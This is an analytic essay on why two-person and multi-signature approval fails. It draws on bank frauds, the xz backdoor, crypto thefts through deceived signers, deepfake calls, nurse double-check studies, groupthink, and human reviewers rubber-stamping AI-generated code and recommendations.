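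Comparing each day's SWIFT messages with the accounts would have caught the scheme no matter who took part. The bank's rules required this comparison, and its internal investigators concluded that it alone "would have nailed the whole act". The regional office received only two of the branch's twelve monthly comparison reports in 2017 but still certified that the branch was following the rules. In August 2016, India's central bank had warned banks of a similar fraud elsewhere. It advised them to consider linking SWIFT to their accounting systems and requiring a third level of approval for large transactions. The link would probably have been more useful than the third approver, because it would have recorded each message automatically even if all the approvers were colluding.

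According to The Quint's *PNB Adopts Strict SWIFT Controls After Nirav Modi Fraud Case*, the bank allowed only officers to start SWIFT messages after the fraud. This protects junior staff from pressure to enter false messages, but two officers can still collude.

### An outsider earns the trusted role: xz

Bribing an approver is risky because the approver may report the offer. A patient attacker can become an approver instead. This happened to xz Utils, a free file-compression program that most Linux systems include. For years a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it.

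The software engineer Russ Cox reconstructed the attack in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful, harmless changes. The next year several other accounts complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. By early 2023 Tan could add code directly and was publishing new versions. The person or team behind Tan may well have also run the accounts that complained, which looked to Collin like a group of dissatisfied users.

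Tan weakened outside checks too. Google runs a service that looks for bugs in free software by feeding it random data. Tan became the contact for its reports on xz and later had part of the testing switched off, which may have helped hide the backdoor that Tan went on to add.

In February 2024 Tan released a version with a backdoor. It would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on affected machines through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it the following month after noticing that logins on a test machine took half a second too long. By then it had mainly reached test versions of Linux systems. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was.

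A rule requiring Collin to approve each of Tan's changes would have made the attack harder, but perhaps not by much. Collin had seen two years of good work from Tan. Tan had also disguised the harmful code as test files. The script that activated it was only in the package users downloaded, so reviewers who read every change to the project's repository would have missed it. A build system that makes releases only from reviewed code would have closed this gap, but reviewers would still have had to recognize the disguised files.

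The case also exposes a weakness in counting approvers. A company can check that two employees are different people, but a volunteer project may know its contributors only by their account names. An attacker who earns trust under two names can then give both of the approvals that a two-person rule requires.

### A deceived chief executive overrides the check: Heartland

Heartland Tri-State Bank was a farm bank in Elkhart, Kansas, a town of about 2,000 people. Between May 30 and July 7, 2023, its chief executive, Shan Hanes, made ten wires totaling $47.1 million of the bank's money to a cryptocurrency account in his own name, then sent the money on to scammers. The bank had $13.7 million in capital and had to borrow heavily to fund the wires. Regulators closed it on July 28.

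The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024) describes the apparent scam, in which scammers build a relationship with the victim, introduce an investment with invented returns, and ask for larger and larger sums. Hanes had made small transfers through another bank as early as January. He was a deceived insider, but also a malicious one, because he took money he had no right to invest. A federal judge sentenced him in 2024 to more than 24 years in prison for embezzlement.

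The wires looked unusual for the bank. It had sent only one wire above $1 million in April 2022, but these ranged from $1.4 million to $10.3 million and named a cryptocurrency platform as the recipient. Three of the first seven also exceeded the bank's daily limit of $5 million per sender.

On June 24 the board lowered the limit to $3 million, required more than one employee to complete each wire, and required an officer's approval. Staff then processed three more of Hanes's wires, all above the new limit, although a second person took part as the dual-control rule required.

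Hanes was these employees' boss, so the scammers did not have to deceive them. He had worked at Heartland and its predecessor for about 30 years, was one of the larger shareholders in its parent company, and held leading roles in the town. The inspector general concluded that this made the employees reluctant to question him. The chief financial officer, who approved wires, was also the compliance officer responsible for reporting suspicious ones. He alerted regulators on July 21, two weeks after the last wire. Reporting the first wires would have meant reporting his boss and drawing attention to any wires he had approved himself.

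Examiners described Hanes as a "dominant official" in 2017 and 2022, but also judged the bank's dual controls and separation of duties to be sound. Both judgments could be accurate, because the controls may have worked well for requests from anyone except Hanes.

A senior regulator suggested that wires above a certain size should need the board's approval. This seems right, since six of Heartland's nine directors came from outside the bank and did not report to Hanes. But four of the ten wires were within the limit then in force, so the board would have needed to set its threshold well below that limit to see them all. The directors would also have needed to question Hanes's explanation, but most were farmers and local business owners who may have trusted him.

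### Are two people more honest than one?

A partner can make cheating feel like loyalty, though a second person might also make it less likely because people dislike behaving badly in front of others. Weisel and Shalvi (2015) tested this in *The collaborative roots of corruption*. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number to a partner, who then rolled in private and reported a number too. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number in euros. Otherwise, neither earned anything.

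Honest pairs would match in about 17% of rounds, since one roll in six matches by luck. The pairs in the experiment reported matches in about 82% of rounds, compared with about 55% for individuals who rolled and reported alone. At those rates, the second player must have lied in roughly 78% of the rounds where the dice did not match, and the individuals in about 46%. When lying benefited only the other player, reported matches fell to about 42% of rounds. Changing either player's pay so that the two gained unequally also reduced lying.

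*Collaborative dishonesty* (Leib et al., 2021) reviews experiments of this kind, combining 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants. Groups lied more when the stakes were higher and less when their lies hurt a third party. People lied more if their partners did, and lying grew as a task went on. This fits Shetty's scheme, which allegedly ran for years, but the experiments involved small sums and no risk of prison, so they are weak evidence of how often bankers collude.

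These games have no approver, because neither player has the job of checking the other. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) came closer by testing two-person approval, also called the four-eyes principle, in a bribery game. Corruption increased when pairs made the decisions instead of individuals. In the partners' messages, arguments about their own profit tended to crowd out concern for the people the bribe would hurt.

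The result conflicts with the usual advice to add a second signature wherever bribery is likely, but it isn't a good reason for a bank to drop the rule. Schikora's partners made a joint decision and shared its rewards, whereas a bank's approver normally earns the same salary whether or not a payment goes through, and can report the requester. The experiments are more worrying for teams like Barings' managers, whose bonuses depended on the profits they were supposed to question.

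## What happens when every approver sees the same false picture?

A check can also fail when every approver is loyal and follows the rule. On February 21, 2025, three executives of Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, each approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's own accounts. Together, their genuine signatures gave hackers control of an account holding more than $1.4 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean operation.

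### Three signatures through one web page

Bybit kept a large reserve of ether, a digital currency, in a "cold" wallet, whose keys stay offline, and occasionally used it to top up a "hot" wallet connected to the internet. According to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), reprinted from The New York Times, the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve the transfer. They did this through a web page belonging to Safe, an outside supplier of wallet software. The hackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and used it to alter the page's code.

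*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that the altered code left the page working normally for Safe's other customers. When a Bybit executive opened the request, the page displayed the intended transfer, but approving it signed a different instruction. The code then restored the original details, so the next executive also saw the intended transfer. Zhou, who signed last, said that all the signers had seen the same disguised page, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*.

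The instruction they signed replaced the program that governed the wallet with one the hackers had written. The hackers then emptied the wallet themselves. An approval limit that rises with the size of a payment would have missed this, because the instruction's stated amount was zero.

An interim forensic report, described in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), traced the theft to one developer's computer, which did not belong to Bybit. *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published by the security company Trail of Bits on the day of the theft, had suggested that the hackers got into several executives' devices, but they had to compromise only this one machine to obtain all three signatures. Vetting Bybit's executives more thoroughly or watching them for signs of disloyalty would not have helped.

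If Bybit had required ten signatures, ten executives would have opened the same page and seen the same false transfer details. The hackers would have waited longer for the signatures but would not have needed any further deception.

### What a second screen could have shown

The executives had another source of information, the screens on the small hardware devices that held their signing keys. The altered web page did not control what those screens displayed. In *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, published in Communications of the ACM, Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a company that traces stolen cryptocurrency, says the signers approved the transaction without checking the full details on the device.

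The executives were probably less careless than this makes them sound. Rivas and colleagues compared how the real and the substituted instructions would look on such a device. Some models show only a code to approve. Better ones would have shown a different destination and type of operation, but in long strings of characters that few people could interpret. Bybit had also carried out a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type on January 14, so even an executive who noticed the change might have thought it was normal.

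Suppose each signer independently has a 10% chance of studying the device's screen and understanding it. The chance that at least one does so is about 27% with three signers and about 65% with ten. Extra signers can help a little, but only because each adds another chance that someone will check the device instead of relying on the web page. If the device shows nothing a person can read, the chance is zero however many people sign.

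A useful device would have shown in plain language that the instruction would hand control of the wallet to a new program. To do that, it would have had to decode the instruction itself, which is hard when the wallet software allows almost any kind of operation. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit should have used a simpler program that could only make transfers. The device could then have shown readable details, and the hackers' instruction would have been impossible to carry out.

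They also suggest an internal service that compares every transaction with fixed policies, such as a list of permitted destinations. This seems more reliable than asking executives to read code, but where Bybit placed the service would matter. The wallet accepted any instruction with enough valid signatures, no matter who submitted it, and the hackers submitted this one themselves, so a service that ran after the last signature would have been too late. The service would have had to check the actual data before anyone signed, or hold one of the required keys.

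Bybit had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals, but it probably did not monitor the supplier's web page where the tampering took place.

### Citibank: three approvals, one misunderstanding

Several approvers can make the same mistake even when nobody has altered what is on their screens. In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. Instead, it used its own money to pay off the whole loan, about $894 million, which was not due until 2023.

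The trial judge, Jesse Furman, set out the facts in his February 2021 judgment. Citibank required one person to enter such a payment, a second to check the entry, and a third, more senior person to give final approval. The first two worked for a contractor in India, and the third was a Citibank manager in Delaware. To make the interest payment, they had to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the loan, and divert the principal to an internal account so that it would not leave the bank.

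According to the software's manual, diverting the principal required three settings, but all three people believed that one was enough. The manager looked at the entry, noted that the principal was going to the internal account, and approved it. A warning then appeared that money would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning fit both the right payment and the wrong one. When they discovered the loss the next day, they at first thought the software had malfunctioned.

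On paper these approvers were quite independent. They had different employers, worked on different continents, and had no reason to cover for one another. Unlike at Bybit, the information they saw was accurate. They shared only a belief about what that information meant. A fourth approver who had learned the software from the same colleagues would probably have shared that belief too.

A line showing the total about to leave the bank would have helped much more than another approver. Anyone expecting to pay $7.8 million would have noticed $894 million, whether or not they understood the settings.

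The lenders had separate information, since they had received no notice of early repayment and knew that Revlon was in financial trouble. But they also had a good reason not to ask questions, and ten asset managers kept about $500 million. Furman found that they sincerely believed the payment was deliberate and ruled that they could keep the money. An appeals court ruled for Citibank in September 2022, as East & Partners' *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal* (2022) reports, partly because the warning signs should have led the lenders to inquire. Citibank settled with all ten that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

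### Drift: six months of building trust

Drift is a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on Solana, a public blockchain. Its Security Council had five trusted members, any two of whom could together change the exchange's settings. On April 1, 2026, hackers used two members' signatures to take control and stole about $285 million (The Hacker News, 2026).

Drift (2026) says the operation began in fall 2025, when people posing as a trading firm approached Drift's contributors at a conference. They knew the subject well, and their work histories and professional contacts stood up to checking. Over the next six months they met with them at several more conferences in different countries, discussed trading strategies in a group chat, and deposited more than $1 million of their own money on the exchange. Drift says the people at these meetings were not North Koreans, although it attributes the theft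 to a North Korean group that uses intermediaries for such work.

An approver who doubted this firm could have asked colleagues, and several could have honestly replied that they had met its people and worked with them for months. Their answers would have seemed like independent confirmation, but the same group had cultivated all of these colleagues. The $1 million deposit was some evidence that the firm was legitimate, since few fraudsters can afford one, but it was a modest expense for thieves hoping to take $285 million.

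According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*, the hackers got two council members to pre-sign transactions that, unknown to the members, would transfer control of the platform. A Solana transaction normally expires about 90 seconds after it is prepared, but one feature lets a signed transaction stay valid indefinitely, so the hackers held the signatures until they were ready. Even if the two members had become suspicious the next day, they could not have canceled the transactions without knowing what they had signed.

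It remains unclear how the hackers deceived the signers. In April Drift suspected that one contributor had copied a malicious code repository from the supposed trading firm, and that another had installed its test app. Malware on their devices could have disguised the transactions, as the altered web page did at Bybit. A later report on the investigation, *Drift Attributes $280mn Exploit to North Korean Hackers, Outlines Security Overhaul* (2026), states that the hackers won at least two approvals through social engineering (manipulating people instead of breaking into systems), and that nobody had stolen the phrases that can restore a wallet's keys. The two explanations are compatible, because the hackers would first have had to talk someone into installing the malware.

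Drift's low quorum made the hackers' task easier. They could pick the two council members most likely to sign, and the other three never had to see the request. At Bybit, by contrast, every required signer had a chance to object.

The council also had no delay between approval and effect. Tech for Dev, a technical website, dates the switch to a zero-second delay to March 27, five days before the theft. Autheo, a technology company, reports that the hackers made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes. A one-day delay would have given the three members who had not signed anything a chance to notice a pending change of control and ask about it. They would have had less reason than the signers to assume the change was legitimate. But a delay would not have helped if nobody was watching, or if the pending change had looked as obscure as the one Bybit's executives signed.

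### Arup: a call full of colleagues

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call in which all the other participants, who appeared to be the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues, were fake. The employee had been suspicious beforehand but made 15 transfers totaling $25.6 million after seeing them, according to Fortune (2024). Police said the fraudsters had made the videos in advance from public recordings of the real people, and that there was no dialogue with the employee, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024).

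According to MyJoyOnline, Arup said that none of its internal systems had been compromised. The fraudsters did not need to break into them because they could bring the employee into a fake meeting.

It is not publicly known whether Arup's rules required a second approver. If they did, the video call could easily have misled that person too. An approver who joined the call would have seen the same faces. One who didn't might have asked how the employee had verified the request, and the employee could have honestly answered that the chief financial officer and several colleagues had confirmed it on video. That sounds more convincing than a forged email, so the employee's attempt to be careful would have made the second approver more confident.

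Seeing several people on the call gave no more assurance than seeing one, since the same fraudsters had faked them all. Calling the real chief financial officer on a number from the company directory would have provided better evidence than a meeting with twenty colleagues through a link the requester supplied. Asking the people on the call an unexpected question might also have exposed them as recordings, but that test will be much less useful against software that can imitate someone live.

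### Bangladesh Bank: doubts from outside

In February 2016, hackers obtained the login of an employee at Bangladesh's central bank and used it to order 35 payments totaling $951 million from the bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Reuters journalists Das and Spicer reconstructed how most of the theft failed. A panel appointed by the Bangladeshi government suspected that an insider had helped but gave no details.

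The New York Fed rejected all 35 orders because they did not name the intermediary banks. The rejection showed the hackers what to fix, and they sent corrected orders the same day. Five of these, worth $101 million, went through automatically because they had the right format and valid SWIFT authentication. Neither check could expose the theft, because the hackers controlled the system that produced both the messages and the authentication.

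The Fed stopped the other 30 orders with information that the hackers did not control. The address of the receiving bank in the Philippines included the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions. The bank had nothing to do with either, but the match led staff to examine the orders more closely. They saw that many of the payees were individuals, which was very odd for a central bank. The Fed's own records would have shown that Bangladesh Bank had sent it 285 payment orders in the previous eight months, fewer than two per working day, and that none had gone to an individual.

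Other banks caught one of the five payments that had already left. The hackers had sent $20 million to a supposed foundation in Sri Lanka but misspelled the word as "fundation". The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared* reports that the intermediary Deutsche Bank and a Sri Lankan bank both queried the payment, and the money came back. In Financial Advisor's *Printer Error Triggered Race to Halt $1B Cyber Heist*, an official of the Sri Lankan bank said the size of the payment had also raised concern. The remaining $81 million went to the Philippines, and most of it disappeared.

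A person familiar with the Fed's handling of the orders called the outcome a "total fluke". That is a fair judgment of the Fed's controls, which had no way to spot fraud in real time. But the luck depended on separate sources of information, because the hackers could not foresee every name on a US sanctions list or every oddity that a clerk in another country might notice. At Bybit, the hackers controlled what all three executives saw on the web page, so a lucky accident was much less likely.

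The outside banks also had no reason to want these payments to go through, unlike Revlon's lenders, who benefited from believing that the payments they received were genuine.

Separate information was of little use until somebody looked at it. The four payments to the Philippines that the Fed had already cleared also contained the word "Jupiter", but nobody reviewed them before the money left. The Fed usually checked for unusual patterns the day after a payment request, whereas credit card companies often check before approving a purchase.

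The Fed then sent Bangladesh Bank its questions about the orders over the system that the hackers had sabotaged. Its staff queried 12 of the orders on Thursday evening, New York time, and sent two more messages on Friday. The hackers had disabled the printer that normally printed incoming messages, and a Bangladesh Bank official assumed that it had broken down again. Staff in Dhaka did not see the questions until Saturday afternoon. They then emailed, telephoned and faxed New York, using contacts that the Fed monitored only on weekdays.

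The hackers only had to keep the Fed's questions from reaching Dhaka for two days, and they appear to have chosen a weekend for that reason. They had not deceived the Fed staff who were asking. The Fed has since set up a 24-hour telephone line for about 250 account holders, so that a bank can still report it if its payment system is taken over.

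## Why do second approvers sign without checking?

The New York Fed's staff questioned the orders from Bangladesh Bank, but many second approvers never question a request. Suppose a manager receives 50 payment requests a day, each takes ten minutes to check properly, and one in 10,000 is fraudulent. Checking them all would take more than eight hours a day and would find about one fraud every 200 working days. A manager who signs everything unread will be right 9,999 times out of 10,000, and colleagues will probably be grateful for the speed. But when the manager signs without reading, a fraudster has to manipulate only the requester.

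### How a backup can reduce safety

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to post more guards at US nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) gave three reasons why extra people can make a site less safe.

One problem is a shared cause of failure, or "common-mode error". An extra aircraft engine helps if another one stops, but it can also catch fire and bring down the plane. Similarly, an extra guard might be working for terrorists. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

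Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) retells an example from Sagan's earlier work. During the Cold War, the US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling above its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. If the station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or a communications link had failed. The bomber crashed about seven miles from the station. If it had hit the station, both would have gone silent, as they might have in a Soviet attack.

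Sagan's second reason is "social shirking", in which people do less because they expect others to do the work. In August 2007, a B-52 flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that its pilots thought were conventionally armed. Sagan writes in *On the Brink*, in The American Scholar, that nobody double-checked the missiles because everyone assumed someone else would.

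The third is overcompensation, which means taking more risks because a backup exists. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, compares this to driving faster with a seat belt on. A requester might likewise prepare payments carelessly, expecting the approver to catch any mistakes. Norman adds that the most dedicated workers often defeat safeguards that slow them down, for example by propping open locked doors. Similarly, an approver may sign a request unread to help a busy colleague.

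Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had public data on how strong these effects were. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then 84% effective, four are 76%, and six are useless. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. Total effectiveness then climbs to about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. Bunn also pointed out that a site with very few guards may not have enough people for a two-person rule.

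Even by Sagan's numbers, two guards do better than one, which supports having a second approver. The pair would do worse than a lone guard only if each became less than 50% effective, so it matters a lot whether the first approver relaxes as well as the second.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated a guard force using Sagan's three mechanisms. Shirking alone wasted money but did not make the site less safe than before. It did more damage when combined with infiltration, because managers hired more guards to make up for the lost effort and so let in more infiltrators. But Ghaffarzadegan also had to assume the strength of each effect. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a panel discussion at Stanford, Sagan said that his exchange with Bunn had made them both realize how little good empirical work existed on insider threats.

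### Checking after someone else

Psychologists have since measured how people check work that someone else has already checked. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone. Others received images with defects already marked, supposedly by a robot. The marks were correct for the first 240 images, but five defects in the last 80 were left unmarked. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five, and those paired with the robot found 3.3.

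The images were blurred except where a student moved the mouse, so the researchers could record how much each student examined. The two groups examined about the same area, took about the same time and rated their own effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the robot's partners looked at the defects without really taking them in. The study was small, but it suggests that a company can't use the time approvers keep a document open to tell whether they are checking it properly.

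*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested pairs of people searching noisy images for a rare letter. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked, and both worked about as hard as people searching alone. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for individuals. Two people working independently should find about 64% between them, so working in a pair did not hurt performance.

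In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a very reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. When the marks stopped in the last quarter of the test, second inspectors found 3.1 of the nine targets, about as many as people working alone (3.2), while pairs found 6.1.

These results are more encouraging than Sagan's argument. The first inspectors did not become less careful when someone would check after them, and a second inspector added a lot despite working faster. But some earlier studies that Cymek reviews found much larger losses. In a simulated chemical plant, second checkers who could see the first person's verdicts checked substantially less. In another study, two people monitoring an automated system at the same time together checked no more of its decisions than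 one person did alone.

Cymek also describes an experiment in which people checked a document for errors after someone else. They spent less time and missed more errors only when the first checker was highly reliable. This is a serious problem with manipulated insiders, because an approver will probably check least carefully when a colleague with an excellent record makes the request. A treasurer who sincerely believes an outsider's story may have such a record, and Jia Tan spent two years building one before adding the backdoor to xz.

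People are also worse at finding things they rarely see. Airports therefore insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans. A bank could similarly plant test requests that look fraudulent. This would also show the bank which approvers were reading the requests.

### Two nurses, one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "this is 5 milligrams of morphine, right?" and the second confirms it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, notes that a record of a completed check doesn't show which kind it was.

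Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 (1%) received an independent one. About 93% received a primed check, and the rest an incomplete check or none. When double-checking was mandatory, the researchers found no significant link between it and fewer errors. When it was optional, the odds of an error were about 29% lower if nurses did it. Perhaps nurses paid more attention when they had a reason to ask for a check, but those who ask may also be more careful in general.

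The study included only 36 independent checks, so it provides almost no evidence about how well they work. Earlier research has the same gap. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that a systematic review (Koyama et al., 2020) found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking, and that most of the studies reviewed had not established whether nurses were checking independently. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites the same review as showing that double-checking is not effective, which overstates the finding.

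*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports an older comparison that did find a benefit, with 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines after double-checks and 2.98 after single checks. That is one error prevented per roughly 1,160 medicines, and the original researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically.

Simulations show how a double-check can fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, the double-check could have caught 29 errors, but all of them reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step without noticing the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. Interruptions, crowded wards, the lack of a free second nurse and a belief that the check isn't needed all make proper checks less likely.

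### An order from a doctor

An approver may notice a problem and still give way to someone senior. In a 1966 study by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, a man telephoned 22 nurses, introduced himself as a doctor they had never met, and told each of them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital rules did not allow nurses to act on such a call. Twenty-one of the 22 were on their way to give the drug, actually a sugar pill, when the researchers stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would refuse, so asking approvers what they would do is not a good test of an approval rule.

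When Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried to repeat the study in 1977, only two of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. But this time the nurses knew the drug, Valium, well, the caller used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, and the nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Medical culture may also have changed since the first study. Neither study was large, but together they suggest that approvers defer to rank most when they are alone and unsure of their own knowledge.

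Separate evidence helps only if the approver feels entitled to act on it. Hofling's nurses did not act on the correct dose printed on the label, and Heartland's staff likewise processed wires above the bank's limit because their chief executive had asked for them.

### Twice as much to review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Changes per active developer rose from about 21 to 44 a month. The total number of changes more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to read. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

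| Share of code changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. Almost a third of changes involved no second human.

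The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence that the remaining reviews were thorough. Developers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and they may fix it with a new change instead. He and colleagues looked for a surge of such fixes after AI-written changes and found none, but their data could not link a fix to the change that caused the problem. AI reviewers may also have caught mistakes that humans used to catch. If a manipulated insider adds a well-hidden backdoor, it does not cause a revert until someone finds it.

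A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully, and may sensibly save comments for the changes that need them. After the company set its target, reviewers were evidently still reading some AI-written changes closely. Those changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion.

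### Approving what an AI recommends

People who approve an AI's work face the same temptation as the robot's partners, because the AI is usually right. In a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six cases to diagnose, along with recommendations from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with about 85% for the doctors who received correct recommendations. All 44 had completed a course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

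Relying on AI can also make people worse at checking it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI became less able to understand, read and debug code, which are skills a reviewer needs.

Humans at AI companies increasingly act as approvers. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task while a human supervises and approves the results. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition does not require the human to understand the results. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also analyzed leading open-source AI projects and found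 that the amount of new code grew while human review comments per line fell.

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If nobody on the team can, work on it stops until somebody does. The prospect of an audit might make people check more carefully. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and were less inclined to trust automation blindly. A bank or a software company could similarly ask approvers, for a random sample of requests, what they checked and what would have made them refuse. Good answers would be much harder to fake than a signature, though an approver who had been persuaded might still give them.

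## Why do committees and boards approve what members doubt?

An approver may read a request carefully, find something wrong, and still vote yes. The risk is greatest on committees and boards, where members can see or guess what the others think before they vote. If seven of nine directors simply follow the first two, requiring all nine to vote on a transaction protects the company little more than requiring two signatures.

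### Groupthink and the Bay of Pigs

On April 17, 1961, a small army of CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated it within three days. President Kennedy had discussed the plan for weeks with some of the ablest people in the government, yet afterwards he asked, "How could we have been so stupid?"

In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. They avoid criticism without quite noticing, even in their own thinking, rather than holding it back for fear of punishment. Turner and Pratkanis (1998) write in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* that Janis expected this in cohesive groups that are under stress, are cut off from experts, examine few options, and have a leader who pushes a favored solution.

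Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think they cannot fail, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted, and see their enemies as evil, weak or stupid. They put pressure on anyone who raises doubts, keep their own doubts to themselves, and mistake other people's silence for agreement. Some also appoint themselves "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the leader.

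Most of these occurred in the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, objected to the plan in writing but asked only "a few timid questions" at the meetings. Kennedy let the CIA rebut each doubt immediately, and when he asked his advisers to vote one by one, he left Schlesinger out. Kennedy's brother Robert told Schlesinger not to push the matter further. Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group. One was his deputy, whose memo, Bowles (1961), *A U.S. Diplomat Expresses Misgivings About the Bay of Pigs Invasion*, had warned about the plan's legality, risks and effect on world opinion.

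The records conflict on whether Rusk himself opposed the plan. The State Department has published an official's notes of a meeting on April 4, in the same collection as Lemnitzer's *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1961). According to these notes, Rusk opposed the plan, as did Senator William Fulbright, whom Kennedy had invited. But the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* describes Fulbright as the only opponent at that meeting, and in the CIA's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Hearing on Cuba* (1961), Rusk tells senators that the senior advisers were unanimous. The official wrote the notes a month after the meeting and may have misremembered. If the notes are right, Rusk was already leaving his opposition out of his own account by May 1.

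Schlesinger's objection was also milder than Janis suggests. Kennedy asked for his opinion after the April 4 meeting. Schlesinger replied the next day that he opposed the landing, but its risks only "slightly" outweighed those of abandoning it.

A franker discussion would still have relied on a bad briefing. According to the National Security Archive (2026), the CIA's inspector general later found that the agency had no intelligence that many Cubans would join the invaders, and that its officials had misled the White House about the chances of success. Kennedy's remaining doubts largely faded after a confident telegram from Jack Hawkins, a Marine colonel who had helped prepare the force he was assessing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had reservations but gave the impression that they approved.

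Other scholars have explained the Bay of Pigs decision by factors outside the group's dynamics. Roderick Kramer argued in 1998 that Kennedy judged his options mainly by their political consequences. This fits the State Department's summary, which describes his reluctance to disband the exiles and take the blame for losing Cuba to communism. Gleijeses (1995) concluded that the CIA and the White House each assumed the other understood them, when they were "speaking in utterly different tongues". Some advisers may still have censored themselves, but if these explanations are right, more candor alone is less likely to have stopped the invasion.

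### What the experiments support

Janis's theory of groupthink is famous, but Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of it in 25 years. None supported the theory's whole causal sequence, in which certain conditions produce symptoms of groupthink and those symptoms lead to bad decisions. Few of the experiments showed that groupthink made decisions worse.

Some parts of Janis's groupthink theory have more support than others. In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser (1998) reviewed 11 laboratory studies and found little evidence that cohesion, the condition Janis considered most important, leads to groupthink. In one study, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups, perhaps because friends find it easier to disagree than strangers do.

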